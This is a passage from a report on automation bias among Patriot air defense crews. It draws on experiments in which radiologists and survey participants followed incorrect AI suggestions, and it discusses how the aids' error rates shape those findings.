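Both surveys also asked for the participant's own answer before showing the advice. In either Patriot mode, the crew sees the computer's label first. If Adelman is right about early impressions, answering first protects people from automation bias, and Patriot crews may be more easily swayed by the computer than the cadets were by the advice. An air defense system could hide its label until an operator had entered a judgment. The earlier worked example suggests there would be time for this against an aircraft but hardly any against a ballistic missile.

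### Whether experience protects people

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

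The participants were specialists doing a version of their own job. The more experienced ones did better, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. A run of ten correct suggestions may have caused many of these errors, and a Patriot crew may have watched the computer classify hundreds of tracks correctly.

Other experiments give more reason for confidence in professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted earlier experiments by who took part. Nine had found automation bias and four had not. All four that found none used specialists on tasks that fitted their work, and three of the nine that found bias also did this and found much weaker bias than the rest. Five of the nine had hired online pieceworkers, who gain by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. This pattern suggests that a well-trained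 crew would do better than the public in the surveys. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory doubted that the crews of 2003 were well trained. If they were not, they would be closer to the inexperienced radiologists.

Almost all of these experiments used machines that fail far more often than would be acceptable in a fielded weapon. The radiologists' suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, and the advice in the surveys was wrong about half the time. In a simulated command task in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, 40 of 200 recommendations were wrong, after a block of 50 that were all correct. Frequent errors keep people alert, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. These experiments may therefore understate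 how often an operator would approve a rare false label, or fail to veto one.

Researchers set the computer's error rate high for a practical reason. If it mislabeled only one aircraft in 1,000, they would need to show 100,000 aircraft to collect 100 responses to wrong labels. Participants in the 1985 experiment judged about 500 aircraft in a two-hour session after practice, so this would take 200 sessions, and most people would never see more than one or two errors. An army could run such a test more cheaply than a university by occasionally labeling a friendly jet as a missile in the simulator shifts that its crews already work.
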